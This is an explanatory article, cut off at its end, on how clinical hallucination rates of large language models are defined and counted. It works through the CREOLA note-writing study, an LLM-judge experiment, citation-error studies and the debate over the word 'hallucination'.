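# How clinical hallucination is defined and counted, and why published rates rarely compare

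## What a clinical hallucination rate is, worked through on one study

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to a prompt. Clinicians use LLMs to draft consultation notes and summarise medical records, and both clinicians and patients ask them medical questions. Sometimes the output contains something with no basis, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned or a journal article that does not exist, and researchers call this hallucination. For measurement, a hallucination is content in the output that the reference does not support. The reference is whatever a checker compares the output with, which may be a transcript of the consultation, the patient's record, the medical literature or expert opinion. A hallucination rate measures how often such content occurs.

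Published hallucination rates in medicine vary widely. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in a large set of consultation notes. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimates 0.73 hallucinations per summary for ChatEHR, a tool Stanford clinicians use to query their patients' records. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) reports at least one hallucination in 89.8% of five models' responses to orthodontics questions, many of which deliberately included an invented detail. The three studies measured different things, so their figures don't contradict each other.

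### Numerator, denominator and rule

Behind each figure is a fraction that somebody obtained by following a rule. Raters (the people, usually clinicians, who label the output) go through a set of units, decide for each one whether it breaks the rule, and divide:

hallucination rate = units with unsupported content ÷ all units that the raters checked

A hallucination rate may be counted per sentence, per factual claim or per complete response. If one sentence in a thirty-sentence note is invented, the rate is 3% by sentence and 100% by note. The 0.73 from Shah and colleagues is the average number of hallucinations per summary. One summary can contain several, so the average could exceed 1 and makes no sense as a percentage.

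The rule for what counts as a hallucination can change the result as much as the unit of counting. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, an evaluation of software that turns nurses' speech into notes, a hallucination is any content without support in the transcript for the same case. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* defines it as a recommendation or rationale that conflicts with current clinical guidelines or contradicts the details of the case. If a note contains sensible advice that nobody gave, that advice is a hallucination under the first definition but may well not be under the second. The reverse is true of advice that the clinician did give, against the guidelines. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review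 of 21 sources, offers no pooled rate because the sources differed in design, model, setting and outcome measure as well as in their definition of hallucination.

### Tasks and the references they allow

The reference a study can use depends largely on the task. In note writing, the model drafts the clinical note from a consultation transcript, so the transcript is the obvious reference. For record summaries, the reference is the patient's chart, which in ChatEHR can span several years of notes, orders and laboratory results. Question answering often has no source document, so the checker has to find a reference elsewhere. Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) tested answers against textbook material, a fixed source that existing medical question sets rarely supply.

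Citations are a separate task because a bibliographic database can settle whether an article exists, but the error rate still depends on what counts as an error. Allaf and Ozcan cite an earlier analysis of references in medical text from ChatGPT, which found that 47% were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were real and accurate. The error rate is 47% if only invented references count, and 93% if real articles with wrong details count too.

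Faithfulness is agreement with the source that the model was given. Factuality is agreement with established medical knowledge, though *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* defines it as agreement with the real world. An output can have one without the other. In a preprint that Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues posted in September 2024, under the same title as the journal article, a model's note gave the clinical assessment as a chronic cough in a patient with asthma, possibly worse because of smoking. This sentence was labelled a "hallucination" because nobody had stated the assessment in the consultation, although it was accurate. It was therefore unfaithful but, as far as anyone could tell, factual. A note can also be faithful but not factual, as when it correctly records a patient's false statement about a drug.

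*Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* also quotes a broader definition of medical hallucination, which covers incorrect or misleading information that could harm clinical decisions or patient outcomes. The cough sentence would probably not count under that definition.

Studies also differ in which kinds of hallucination they count. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither confirms nor rules out. Some studies include both in the numerator, and others use "hallucination" only for additions. Shah and colleagues use the narrower definition. They call a procedure that appears nowhere in the record a hallucination, but they call a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5 an "inaccuracy". They estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, so a study with the wider definition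 would have reported 2.33 hallucinations for the same summaries. Stanford University (2026) reported physicians' feedback on 100 summaries from another of its tools, MedAgentBrief, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, with hallucinations at 2% and inaccuracies at 20%. In both cases, the hallucination figure leaves out most of the false statements because they were classed as inaccuracies.

### How Asgari and colleagues built their figure

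The 1.47% figure is convenient to examine because Asgari and colleagues describe most of the steps that led to it. They all worked for Tortus AI, a London company whose software listens to consultations and drafts the notes. They wrote the article to present CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI), a method for testing such software, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2025.

The study used 25 transcripts from PriMock, a public collection of mock primary care consultations. OpenAI's GPT-4 (the June 2023 version, GPT-4-32k-0613) generated the notes, with the temperature set to 0 to remove most of the randomness from the output. An "experiment" in this study is one configuration of prompt and workflow, run on the 25 transcripts to produce 25 notes. The 18 experiments produced 450 notes in total.

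To check the notes, Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors and paid them £5 per note. The first recruits had one-to-one teaching. Later ones took a short online course and had to answer a questionnaire correctly before they could start. Two doctors read each note. They compared every sentence of the note with the transcript and counted any sentence the transcript didn't support as a hallucination. They also went through the transcript and counted any clinically relevant sentence with no counterpart in the note as an omission. The software highlighted the closest matching passages in the other document, which saved the doctors from searching a long transcript for each sentence but may also have steered where they looked.

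Where the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided. This step is usually called adjudication, but Asgari and colleagues call it consolidation. In their methods section, they describe it more broadly, as a detailed review of all the annotations by the company's team of senior clinicians.

Each hallucination then received one of four types. The examples here come from the preprint.

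| Type | Meaning | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Information with no evidence in the transcript | An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody mentioned | 82 (43%) |
| Negation | The note denies a clinically relevant fact | "No other significant symptoms", when the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot | 56 (30%) |
| Contextual | The note mixes up separate topics | A missed dose of medication, part of the current problem, listed under past medical history | 33 (17%) |
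| Causality | The note supplies a cause that the doctor did not give | Chest pain that is "possibly stress related" | 20 (10%) |

The types are not clearly separated. The sentence about the smoker's cough appears twice among the examples, once as a fabrication and once as an assumed cause. This does not affect the 1.47%, which counts all types together, but it makes the percentages for each type less reliable. The share of each type also seems to depend on the task. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes a study at a Japanese hospital that used the same severity rule and the same four type names. It found 19 hallucinations, of which 12 were contextual and none were negations.

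Each hallucination and omission received a severity label as well as a type. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and "minor" otherwise. TORTUS's *CREOLA*, the company's own account of the work, describes this as assuming the worst case, in which the clinician neither reviews nor corrects the draft. In normal use, the clinician is supposed to do both.

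The major hallucinations and omissions then went through a second assessment, which Asgari and colleagues adapted from the safety assessment of medical devices. It combines the likelihood of an error with the harm that could follow. There are five classes of harm. The lowest, "minor", covers a slight injury to one patient with quick recovery, or mere inconvenience. The death of one patient is "major", and the death of several is "catastrophic". (The word "major" therefore has two senses in this study, and a major hallucination need not be one with "major" harm.) Likelihood also has five levels, which run from "very low", for errors in fewer than 1% of cases, through "medium", at 10% to 60%, up to "very high", above 90%. The two together give a risk score from 1 to 5:

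| Class of harm | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

An error that could kill one patient thus scores 2 if its likelihood is very low, 3 if it is low or medium, and 5 if the error turns up in nearly every note. But each experiment had only 25 notes, so a single affected note is already 4%, which falls in the "low" band. An error can be rated "very low" only if it appears in none of the 25 notes. That is weak evidence that its true frequency is below 1%, because an error that affects one note in twenty would still be absent from a batch of 25 more than a quarter of the time.

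### The counts

The 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, about 29 per note. After adjudication, 191 of these sentences counted as hallucinations, which gives the 1.47% rate (191 ÷ 12,999). Major hallucinations made up 84 of the 191 (44%), or 0.65% of all note sentences.

The omission rate is a percentage of transcript sentences, whereas the hallucination rate is a percentage of note sentences. Across all 18 experiments, the transcripts contained 49,590 sentences, and 1,712 of them (3.45%) held something relevant that the note left out. Of these omissions, 286 (16.7%) were major. There were nine omitted sentences for every hallucinated one, but the rates of 3.45% and 1.47% don't show this because the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes.

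The rule for sorting errors can also change the hallucination rate. If Asgari and colleagues had counted contradictions separately from hallucinations, as Shah and colleagues did, the 56 negations would have left the numerator and the rate would have been 135 ÷ 12,999, or about 1.0%. It might have been lower still, because some of the contextual errors also contradict the transcript. In one, the patient had had a cough for more than three weeks, but the note dates it to two weeks ago.

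One of the study's results shows how easy it is to misread a percentage when its denominator is unclear. Asgari and colleagues write that major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). If these were shares of the 84 major hallucinations, almost two thirds would be in the few remaining sections, which would contradict that ranking. The percentages do fit counts of 40, 20 and 10 out of all 191 hallucinations. On that reading, the plan section held 40 of the 84 major hallucinations, nearly half. This is more worrying than "21%" suggests, because the plan sets out what other staff and the patient should do next.

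### From 3 to 54 with the same model

The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments of very different quality. They all used the same model but differed in the wording of the prompt, the format of the output and, in some cases, the number of steps between transcript and note. Asgari and colleagues state enough counts in the text of the article and the preprint to compare five of the experiments. Each row covers 25 notes.

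| Experiment | Set-up | Hallucinated sentences | Of which major | Omitted sentences | Of which major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Prompt in three parts: goal, template, style | 9 | 4 | 138 | 24 |
| 5 | Model first extracts a list of facts, then writes the note from it | 54 | 25 | 235 | 47 |
| 6 | Output in fixed data fields for a record system | 4 | not stated | 191 | 61 |
| 8 | Three-part prompt with new template and style rules | 8 | 1 | 84 | 10 |
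| 11 | Fixed data fields with stricter headings and style rules | 3 | 2 | 54 | 0 |

Experiment 5 had eighteen times as many hallucinated sentences as experiment 11. Dividing each count by the average of about 722 note sentences per experiment gives rates of roughly 7.5% and 0.4%. The true rates will differ somewhat, because several prompts required very short notes and the number of sentences must have varied.

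In Experiment 5, splitting the text into single facts before writing made everything worse, which is surprising because the step sounds like a way to make a model more careful. Asgari and colleagues judged the set-up too poor to go on to a safety assessment. Yet if its notes are in the pool, as the total of 450 implies, a configuration that nobody would use supplied 28% of the hallucinations (54 of 191) from one eighteenth of the notes.

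The improvements are less certain than the failure. Asgari and colleagues report that the change from experiment 3 to experiment 8 cut major hallucinations by 75%, which is a fall from 4 to 1. According to the preprint, minor ones rose from 5 to 7 at the same time, so the total went from 9 to 8. If both prompts were equally likely to produce major hallucinations, five of them would still split 4 to 1 or more unevenly in over a third of cases (12 of the 32 possible arrangements). The 25% reduction they report between experiments 6 and 11 is a fall from 4 hallucinations to 3, which is even weaker evidence of improvement. The drop in omissions is much larger and harder to attribute to chance, with major ones falling from 61 to none between experiments 6 and 11.

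It is also hard to tell which change to the prompt lowered the count. The stated aim was to change one thing at a time, but the prompt for experiment 8 differs from that for experiment 3 in several ways. It drops the statement that every decision is a matter of life and death, uses a new template, and adds rules about recording allergies, quantities and relevant negative findings. A new set-up also had to run on the same transcripts as its baseline, so the later prompts drew on lessons from the same consultations they were then tested on. Their low counts may not hold for other consultations.

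The pooled rate is less precise than a count of 12,999 sentences suggests, because most of the notes describe the same 25 consultations and the sentences are therefore far from independent. Treating them as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 1.7%, but the rate differs between set-ups by far more than that.

### What went into the pool

Three of the 18 experiments differed from the usual setup, in which GPT-4 wrote a note from a PriMock transcript. In experiment 15, the model made a second pass to try to repair a deliberately bad type of note, full of hallucinations and omissions. In experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes to give a human comparison. Experiment 18 used ACI-Bench, another public set of clinical conversations and notes. It matters whether the 1.47% includes these three experiments when someone quotes it as a model's error rate.

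The pool of 450 notes appears to include experiments 17 and 18, because eighteen experiments of 25 notes make exactly 450 and neither the article nor its supplement mentions an exclusion. If it does include them, Asgari and colleagues cannot be right to describe all 450 notes as LLM-generated from PriMock transcripts.

The transcript sentence count suggests otherwise for one of the three experiments. The total of 49,590 divides evenly by 18, giving 2,755 sentences per experiment, as expected if all 18 experiments used the same 25 transcripts and none used ACI-Bench conversations. This could be a coincidence, with a chance of about one in 18, or somebody may have multiplied one experiment's total by 18, so the composition of the pool remains uncertain. The effect on the overall rate is probably modest, because the three experiments make up a sixth of the notes and the clinicians' notes had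 only slightly more hallucinations than the model's. Still, "1.47% for GPT-4" is a less exact description than its two decimal places imply.

### Who decided, and for which model

Asgari and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the two doctors who read each note, such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Without such a measure, readers can't tell whether the doctors mostly marked the same sentences or whether a large part of the 191 depended on the senior clinician's decision. This matters more for rare events. If raters overlooked a few dozen sentences out of 13,000, hardly anyone would notice, but the rate would change by a fifth or more.

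Company employees also made the final decisions. Outside volunteer doctors did the first reading, but two of the authors reviewed all the annotations and scored the harm. The article discloses that every author worked for Tortus AI at the time of writing, then declares no competing interests. The company sells note-writing software and used the prompts from experiments 1 and 2 in its own product, so it had a commercial interest in a low figure. This does not show that the count is wrong, and the detailed method and the publication of bad results from experiment 5 make the study more credible. Still, an independent team has more freedom to settle doubtful sentences against the product, and with only 191 positive sentences, those decisions can noticeably change the rate.

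The study also tested only one model, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. TORTUS presents the experiments as a case study from early 2024 and expects newer models to have lower error rates, but the study did not measure this. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the models clinicians use at the end of 2026. The study remains useful for its method and for showing that the same model can look good or bad depending on the prompt.

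The 1.47% figure has been repeated without its definition. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, write that a 2025 evaluation of clinical summaries found hallucinations in 1.47% "of outputs" and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%. Both percentages match those of Asgari and colleagues. In that study, however, the 1.47% is a share of sentences. An output would normally be a whole note, and 1.47% of the 450 notes is fewer than seven. The 3.45% covers all omissions, five out of six of which were minor by the study's own rule. Major omissions affected about 0.6% of transcript sentences.

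## What counts as unsupported: the record, medical knowledge and inference

Asgari and colleagues counted a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. Other researchers check the output against guidelines or general medical knowledge, and some add a condition about harm or plausibility. They also disagree about whether inferences count as unsupported. If a patient describes burning pain after meals and the model writes "peptic ulcer disease", a strict checker would count the diagnosis as a hallucination, while a lenient one would accept it as ordinary clinical reasoning.

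### One sentence under seven rules

Suppose a patient with type 2 diabetes sees a doctor about a sore foot. Nobody mentions medication, the patient's record has no medication list, and the patient takes none. The model's note still includes "Takes metformin 500 mg twice a day". Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes, and the dose is ordinary.

The strictest rule requires explicit support in the source. *AgenticSum* (2026), which presents a system for summarising clinical text, uses a language model to detect hallucinations and instructs it to accept a statement only if it is "explicitly and unambiguously stated in the document". The metformin sentence fails this test. It passes a rule that covers only contradictions, because this patient's record contains nothing about metformin. *CuraView* (2026) uses such a rule for discharge summaries, covering statements that "contradict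 information recorded in a patient's EHR" (electronic health record).

*Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a comparison of chatbot answers about a hip disease, checks factual claims against a set of reference sources chosen in advance, including guidelines and consensus statements. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the claim "directly contradicted" those sources or had no support in them. This works for general questions, but medical knowledge can't confirm which tablets a particular patient takes.

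The rule in *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* covers both kinds of statement because it counts conflicts with guidelines and with the case data. The metformin sentence conflicts with neither. According to the methods section, however, reviewers were also meant to look for statements "not supported by the case information", which would include the metformin sentence. The study found hallucinations in 6% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, but it is unclear which of the two rules the reviewers followed.

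*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses a merged rule, under which a hallucination is any claim "not supported by the provided Input or reflects incorrect/non-existent medical facts/knowledge". The metformin sentence is a hallucination under this rule because the input doesn't support it. A model could also be at fault for accurately repeating a medical mistake from its source.

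Some definitions count content as a hallucination only if it is wrong, illogical or without authoritative support, and could also change a clinical decision. The metformin sentence probably qualifies, since the next doctor might raise the dose of a drug the patient has never taken. An invented remark about the patient's holiday would not count.

Whether a plausible addition counts as a hallucination can depend on the task. Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, had GPT-4o play a role, usually the patient, in five teaching cases about care around the time of surgery and answer 547 questions from trainee anaesthetists. In 79 answers (14.4%), the model supplied details not in the case description, such as insulin doses. The researchers had encouraged this to make the patients more realistic. Two reviewers judged every addition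 medically reasonable, so the study reports a hallucination rate of 0%. Trewren and colleagues add that in clinical work such as note-writing, any plausible content without a basis in the source would be an "unfounded fabrication". By that standard, the rate for the same answers would be 14.4%.

The reviewers also applied a generous standard for what was reasonable. One simulated patient denied having any dental crowns, although the examination part of the case described one. The model did not have that part when it answered, and the reviewers reasoned that real patients forget their dental work. A checker who compared the answer with the whole case description would have found a contradiction.

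In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration define hallucinations as plausible errors that are "either impactful or benign to the task at hand". They put obvious errors in a separate class. Plausible errors worry them more because a clinician's intuition and the usual safeguards may not catch them. Plausibility depends on the user, since a mistake that would fool a patient may be obvious to a specialist.

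The table applies each rule to the metformin sentence, first with the ordinary dose and then with ten times as much, which is far above any recommended dose.

| A hallucination is content that ... | 500 mg twice a day | 5,000 mg twice a day |
|---|---|---|
| the source does not state (*AgenticSum*) | Yes | Yes |
| contradicts the source (*CuraView*) | No | No |
| contradicts guidelines or the case data (*Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*) | No | Yes |
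| lacks support in the source or is medically false (*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*) | Yes | Yes |
| lacks support and could change a decision | Yes | Yes |
| is invented and medically unreasonable (Trewren and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| is wrong but plausible (Granstedt and colleagues) | Yes | Not for a reader who knows the drug |

### When the model infers something nobody said

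The metformin sentence is plainly invented, but inferences are harder to classify because they start from something the patient or doctor said.

Asgari and colleagues published some of their labelled sentences with the reasons for the labels. The sentence about the smoker's cough, which was accurate but never stated, counted as a minor hallucination. Another note suggested a respiratory infection or a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), based on the patient's smoking and environmental exposures. The reviewer objected that a note shouldn't make associations that aren't explicit in the transcript, and this sentence counted as a major hallucination. Both sentences are cautious guesses that a doctor might write. The list also has two minor hallucinations that are closer to padding. One is advice, absent from the transcript, to rest and continue with Advil (ibuprofen). The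 other is a statement that the patient had no joint stiffness, when the conversation had covered only the neck.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict rules of this kind penalise a model for doing what doctors do. It comes from the research team at Augnito, which sells documentation software to clinicians. The study concerns SOAP notes, which record what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. According to the Augnito team, writing such a note requires interpretation. Doctors translate everyday words into medical terms, summarise normal findings in stock phrases and write down working diagnoses that they may never have said aloud. A model trained against a measure that penalises all this may produce notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete.

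The team sorts the claims in a note into five tiers, with the second split in two:

| Tier | Kind of claim | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | "I have a headache" becomes "headache" | Supported |
| 2a | Paraphrase | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain" | Supported |
| 2b | Brand or generic name | Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
| 3 | Inference | Burning upper abdominal pain and antacid use become "likely" peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
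| 4 | Speculated overreach | "No family history" becomes a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradiction | A patient who denies drinking gets an alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

Tier 4 is meant for claims with no basis in the conversation, but its example contradicts what the patient said and so belongs in tier 5. The error doesn't change the hallucination rate, because both tiers count as hallucinations. The rate does depend on the boundary between tiers 3 and 4, and no tier covers inferences that are possible but weak.

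#### The experiment

The Augnito team used an LLM to write a SOAP note for each of 100 anonymised transcripts from a range of specialties. They then used an LLM judge, in place of a human rater, to label the claims in the notes. They ran the judge twice, with different instructions. In the first run, a claim counted as hallucinated if it contained information "that was not directly stated in the conversation", and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%.

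For the second round, the prompt also allowed paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any "medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw". The judge first had to look for a direct mention, synonym or paraphrase of each claim anywhere in the facts from the conversation. If it found none, it then had to check whether the claim was a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a change of terminology. It could call the claim a hallucination only if both checks failed. Some claims still had to count as hallucinations, including a specific drug or dose with no equivalent in the conversation, and a test or procedure that nobody had mentioned. The rate fell to 9.1%, while human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

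*Beyond Literal Summarization* attributes the 24.8-percentage-point gap between the first judge and the annotators to valid content that the judge wrongly flagged under the literal rule. This is partly convincing, because the judge rejected some wording that clinicians would not call a hallucination. In the paper's worked example, it rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril.

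But these are failures to recognise the same fact in different words, which has little to do with inference. The worked example lists ten claims that the first judge rejected and the second accepted, of which five are changes of wording and five are inferences. The 100 notes have no such breakdown, so the separate effect of allowing inference is unknown. Unlike the first judge, the second also received entries from medical terminologies and drug references, and it could support a claim in one section of the note with facts from another. The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% combines all these changes.

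Judging by the counts from Asgari and colleagues, allowing inference would probably have a smaller effect where the checkers are doctors who already accept paraphrase. Negations and mixed-up topics made up 89 of their 191 hallucinations, and a rule that allows inference would still count nearly all of these. Even if all the other 102 sentences were reasonable inferences, the rate would fall only from 1.47% to about 0.7%. The real fall would be smaller, because the 102 include errors such as an urgent referral that nobody had mentioned. By comparison, changing the judge in Augnito's study cut the rate almost fourfold.

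#### How far the agreement with humans goes

The main evidence for the second judge is that its average rate of 9.1% is close to the annotators' 10.4%, but the averages can be close even if the judge and the annotators flag different claims. If the annotators flag 104 of 1,000 claims and the judge flags 91 of those same 104, Cohen's kappa is about 0.93, close to perfect agreement. If the judge's 91 claims include none of the annotators' 104, kappa is about −0.1, slightly worse than chance. *Beyond Literal Summarization* has no claim-by-claim comparison, so the true kappa could be anywhere between these two values.

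The human figure also depends on what the annotators understood their task to be. The paper gives neither their number nor their instructions, though it thanks one doctor for manually verifying the notes. Asgari and colleagues' doctors had a strict rule, so they flagged even the accurate sentence about the cough. If Augnito's annotators accepted reasonable inferences, their rate would be closer to that of a judge told to accept them too.

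The judge calls a claim a hallucination only after every other way to accept it has failed, which also lowers the count. A claim can be accepted without support from the transcript, even in the sample consultation that the paper prints in full. The note describes the patient as "alert, in no acute distress". The second judge accepted this as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody mentions vital signs in the transcript.

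The rules also conflict over tests and procedures. A test that nobody mentioned is supposed to count as a hallucination. But the Augnito team says the literal judge was wrong to flag an order for an HbA1c, a diabetes blood test, reasoning that the patient had classic symptoms. The test might well be good practice, but if the doctor didn't order it, a colleague who reads the note may assume that a result is on its way.

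A less obvious problem in the sample note is the patient's "15 pack-year history" of smoking, where one pack-year means 20 cigarettes a day for a year. The patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure assumes a pack a day. Doctors use pack-years to decide who should have lung cancer screening, but the paper's list of claims from this consultation omits the figure. To show that both judges catch genuine fabrications, the list includes a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, neither of which is in the printed note. The pack-year figure is a better test than these easily caught fabrications because it looks like something the patient said.

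Augnito sells the kind of software that such a measure would assess, so it benefits from a lower rate, as did the employer of Asgari and colleagues. The study shows that a literal automated judge can greatly overstate the number of errors, but not that the remaining 9.1% contains all the dangerous ones.

#### The case for strict grounding

The strongest reason to count reasonable inferences is that a later reader may not recognise them as inferences. In the sample consultation, the doctor said that a bacterium called *H. pylori* can cause ulcers, ordered a test for it and started a drug to protect the stomach, but never made a diagnosis. Augnito's own scheme gives "likely" peptic ulcer disease as an acceptable inference, but the note's assessment begins with "Peptic ulcer disease", without the "likely". If the doctor signs the note unchanged, the next clinician will see an established diagnosis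 and have no reason to suspect that software supplied it.

Such a diagnosis can also stop people from looking further. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a consultation about a cough in which the doctor diagnosed diabetes insipidus, a disorder of the body's water balance. The model's summary called the cough "likely a secondary symptom of underlying condition", a link the doctor had not made. A clinician who believed the summary might not investigate the cough and could miss a separate respiratory disease.

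Granstedt and colleagues argue that an error that seems benign can become harmful if someone later uses the output to make a new decision. So it is risky to excuse an unsupported statement just because it makes no difference today.

*AgenticSum* applies the strict view in full, instructing its judge to reject any statement that "requires inference, clinical reasoning, or prior medical knowledge". The judge then doesn't have to decide which inferences are reasonable, and the rule was partly meant to stop it from accepting whatever sounds plausible. But a judge could count knowing that emesis means vomiting as "prior medical knowledge", which would bring back the false alarms of Augnito's first round. A strict rule therefore needs to distinguish rewording from a change in content.

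#### Counting inferences separately

A study can also report inferences as a separate category. Abridge, another company that sells note-writing software, divides claims into five levels of support: directly supported, reasonable inference, questionable inference, unmentioned and contradicted. It grades the severity of unsupported claims separately. With counts for each level, readers could calculate both a strict and a lenient rate. They would also see how many claims are questionable inferences, which raters are most likely to disagree about.

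*TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI doctors in online consultations, uses a much narrower rule for what it calls a typical severe hallucination. The AI doctor must assert, in a definite tone, an existing fact about the patient for which the patient has given no earlier evidence. The fact must also be a hard detail, such as a time, a number, a test result or something about medication ("You take metformin 500 mg twice a day"). Speculation, diagnoses and recommendations are exempt, so "this may be COPD" would not count. An AI doctor can therefore make many unsupported statements and still have a low count of severe hallucinations.

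Some inferences have an answer that a checker can look up. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, which may not state a medicine's active ingredient. A model that supplies a missing ingredient goes beyond the source, but the benchmark counts this as a fabrication only if the ingredient doesn't match a list of accepted answers. This is sensible for drug names, because a brand has known ingredients. But nobody may know until weeks later whether a working diagnosis was right, so a rater who calls one "reasonable" means only that it seemed plausible.

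In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, Bahamonde (2026), a physician, writes about the need to separate what someone observed, inferred and verified, and notes that "unverified is not false". A strict count could show the doctor which sentences to check before signing, without implying that every unsupported sentence is false.

### References that are invented, wrong or irrelevant

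A citation can refer to an invented article, get details wrong, be irrelevant to the question, or fail to support the sentence it follows. Sometimes a checker can't find the reference.

Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025), in *AI in conjunctivitis research*, put two of these faults into one formula:

hallucination rate = fake or inaccurate references ÷ all references generated × 100

The researchers asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for 30 references each about conjunctivitis. ChatGPT returned 15 and DeepSeek 30. Two in each list were fake, which gives rates of 13% and 7%. Their formula also includes inaccurate references, but they did not count the ones they found with incomplete author lists or wrong volume or issue numbers, and they don't report how many there were. If three of ChatGPT's 13 real references had such errors, its rate by the formula would be 5 out of 15, or 33%.

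Each model invented two references, and DeepSeek had the lower rate only because its list was twice as long. Its list also contained duplicate titles, which made the denominator larger without adding new references. Hasnain and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek is the more reliable model, but the comparison is weak evidence of which is better.

Their method also counts a reference as fake if they couldn't verify it. They searched for each title in PubMed, a database of medical literature, and then in Google Scholar, so a real article missing from both would look the same as an invented one. The researchers acknowledge that these databases have gaps and suggest searching others. A separate "not found" category would be more accurate, at least until someone has checked the journal itself.

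Aljamaan (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, scores each kind of fault separately. The score covers six bibliographic items and the relevance of the reference to the keywords in the prompt. Six chatbots received ten medical prompts, each asking for ten references. Google's Bard produced none, which left 500 references from the other five. Of these, 169 (33.8%) had a faulty title and 308 (61.6%) failed on relevance, so the same references give two rates, one nearly double the other. Both rates are averages across chatbots that performed very differently. Elicit and SciSpace had a score of 1, close to the best possible, while ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had 11.

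Relevance to keywords is still a weaker test than support for a claim. An article about antibiotics for conjunctivitis would be relevant to a question on that subject even if it found the opposite of what the chatbot wrote. To test for support, a checker has to read the source and compare it with the chatbot's sentence. A model can do badly on this test even if every article it cites is real and every citation detail is correct. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, tested medical answers with references this way and found that 30% of individual statements were unsupported, even with a version of GPT-4 that could retrieve documents.

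### The dispute over the word

The lack of a common definition goes beyond medicine. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of more than 3,700 records, 333 defined AI hallucination, either in their own words or through a work they cited. The definitions shared no consistent meaning. In machine translation, a hallucination could be text that was fluent but irrelevant, while in summarisation it was content inconsistent with the source document.

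The review shows how varied the usage was, but it doesn't measure how much the differences change error rates. It also has limits as a survey. The researchers searched Google Scholar and reduced about 17,000 records to 89 by requiring exact phrases. They then used ChatGPT 3.5, which can itself hallucinate, to extract the key points from the definitions. The search ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, before most of the medical studies discussed here. A more recent paper, *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, still describes some definitions as "inconsistent or even contradictory".

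The word "hallucination" once had a favourable sense. Maleki and colleagues trace an early use to computer vision in 2000, where "hallucinating" meant adding plausible pixels to make a blurred image more useful. They also report two objections that Østergaard and a co-author raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model has no senses. The second is that the metaphor names a machine's faults after a symptom of mental illness, which may add to the stigma that patients with schizophrenia already face.

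Others object that "hallucination" suggests a failed attempt to see the truth. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* (2024) presents to a medical readership Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument that "bullshit" is more accurate, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for whether it is true. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) take these criticisms seriously but point out that they do not solve the measurement problem, since users still encounter confident falsehoods under any name.

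A new name could still change what researchers count. Maleki and colleagues suggest the alternative "fabrication", which suits an invented referral but poorly describes a note that denies a symptom the patient reported. A study of fabrications might leave such errors out. "Confabulation" could also exclude some errors. Some authors use it for any plausible falsehood, but the nuclear medicine report cites a narrower sense, in which the output must be incorrect and arbitrary, meaning that it varies when the same input is repeated. A false statement that the model makes every time would not count, so researchers would have to run each case several times to identify confabulations.

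## Counting by claim, sentence or response

After deciding what counts as unsupported, researchers have to choose a unit to count. There are four common measures:

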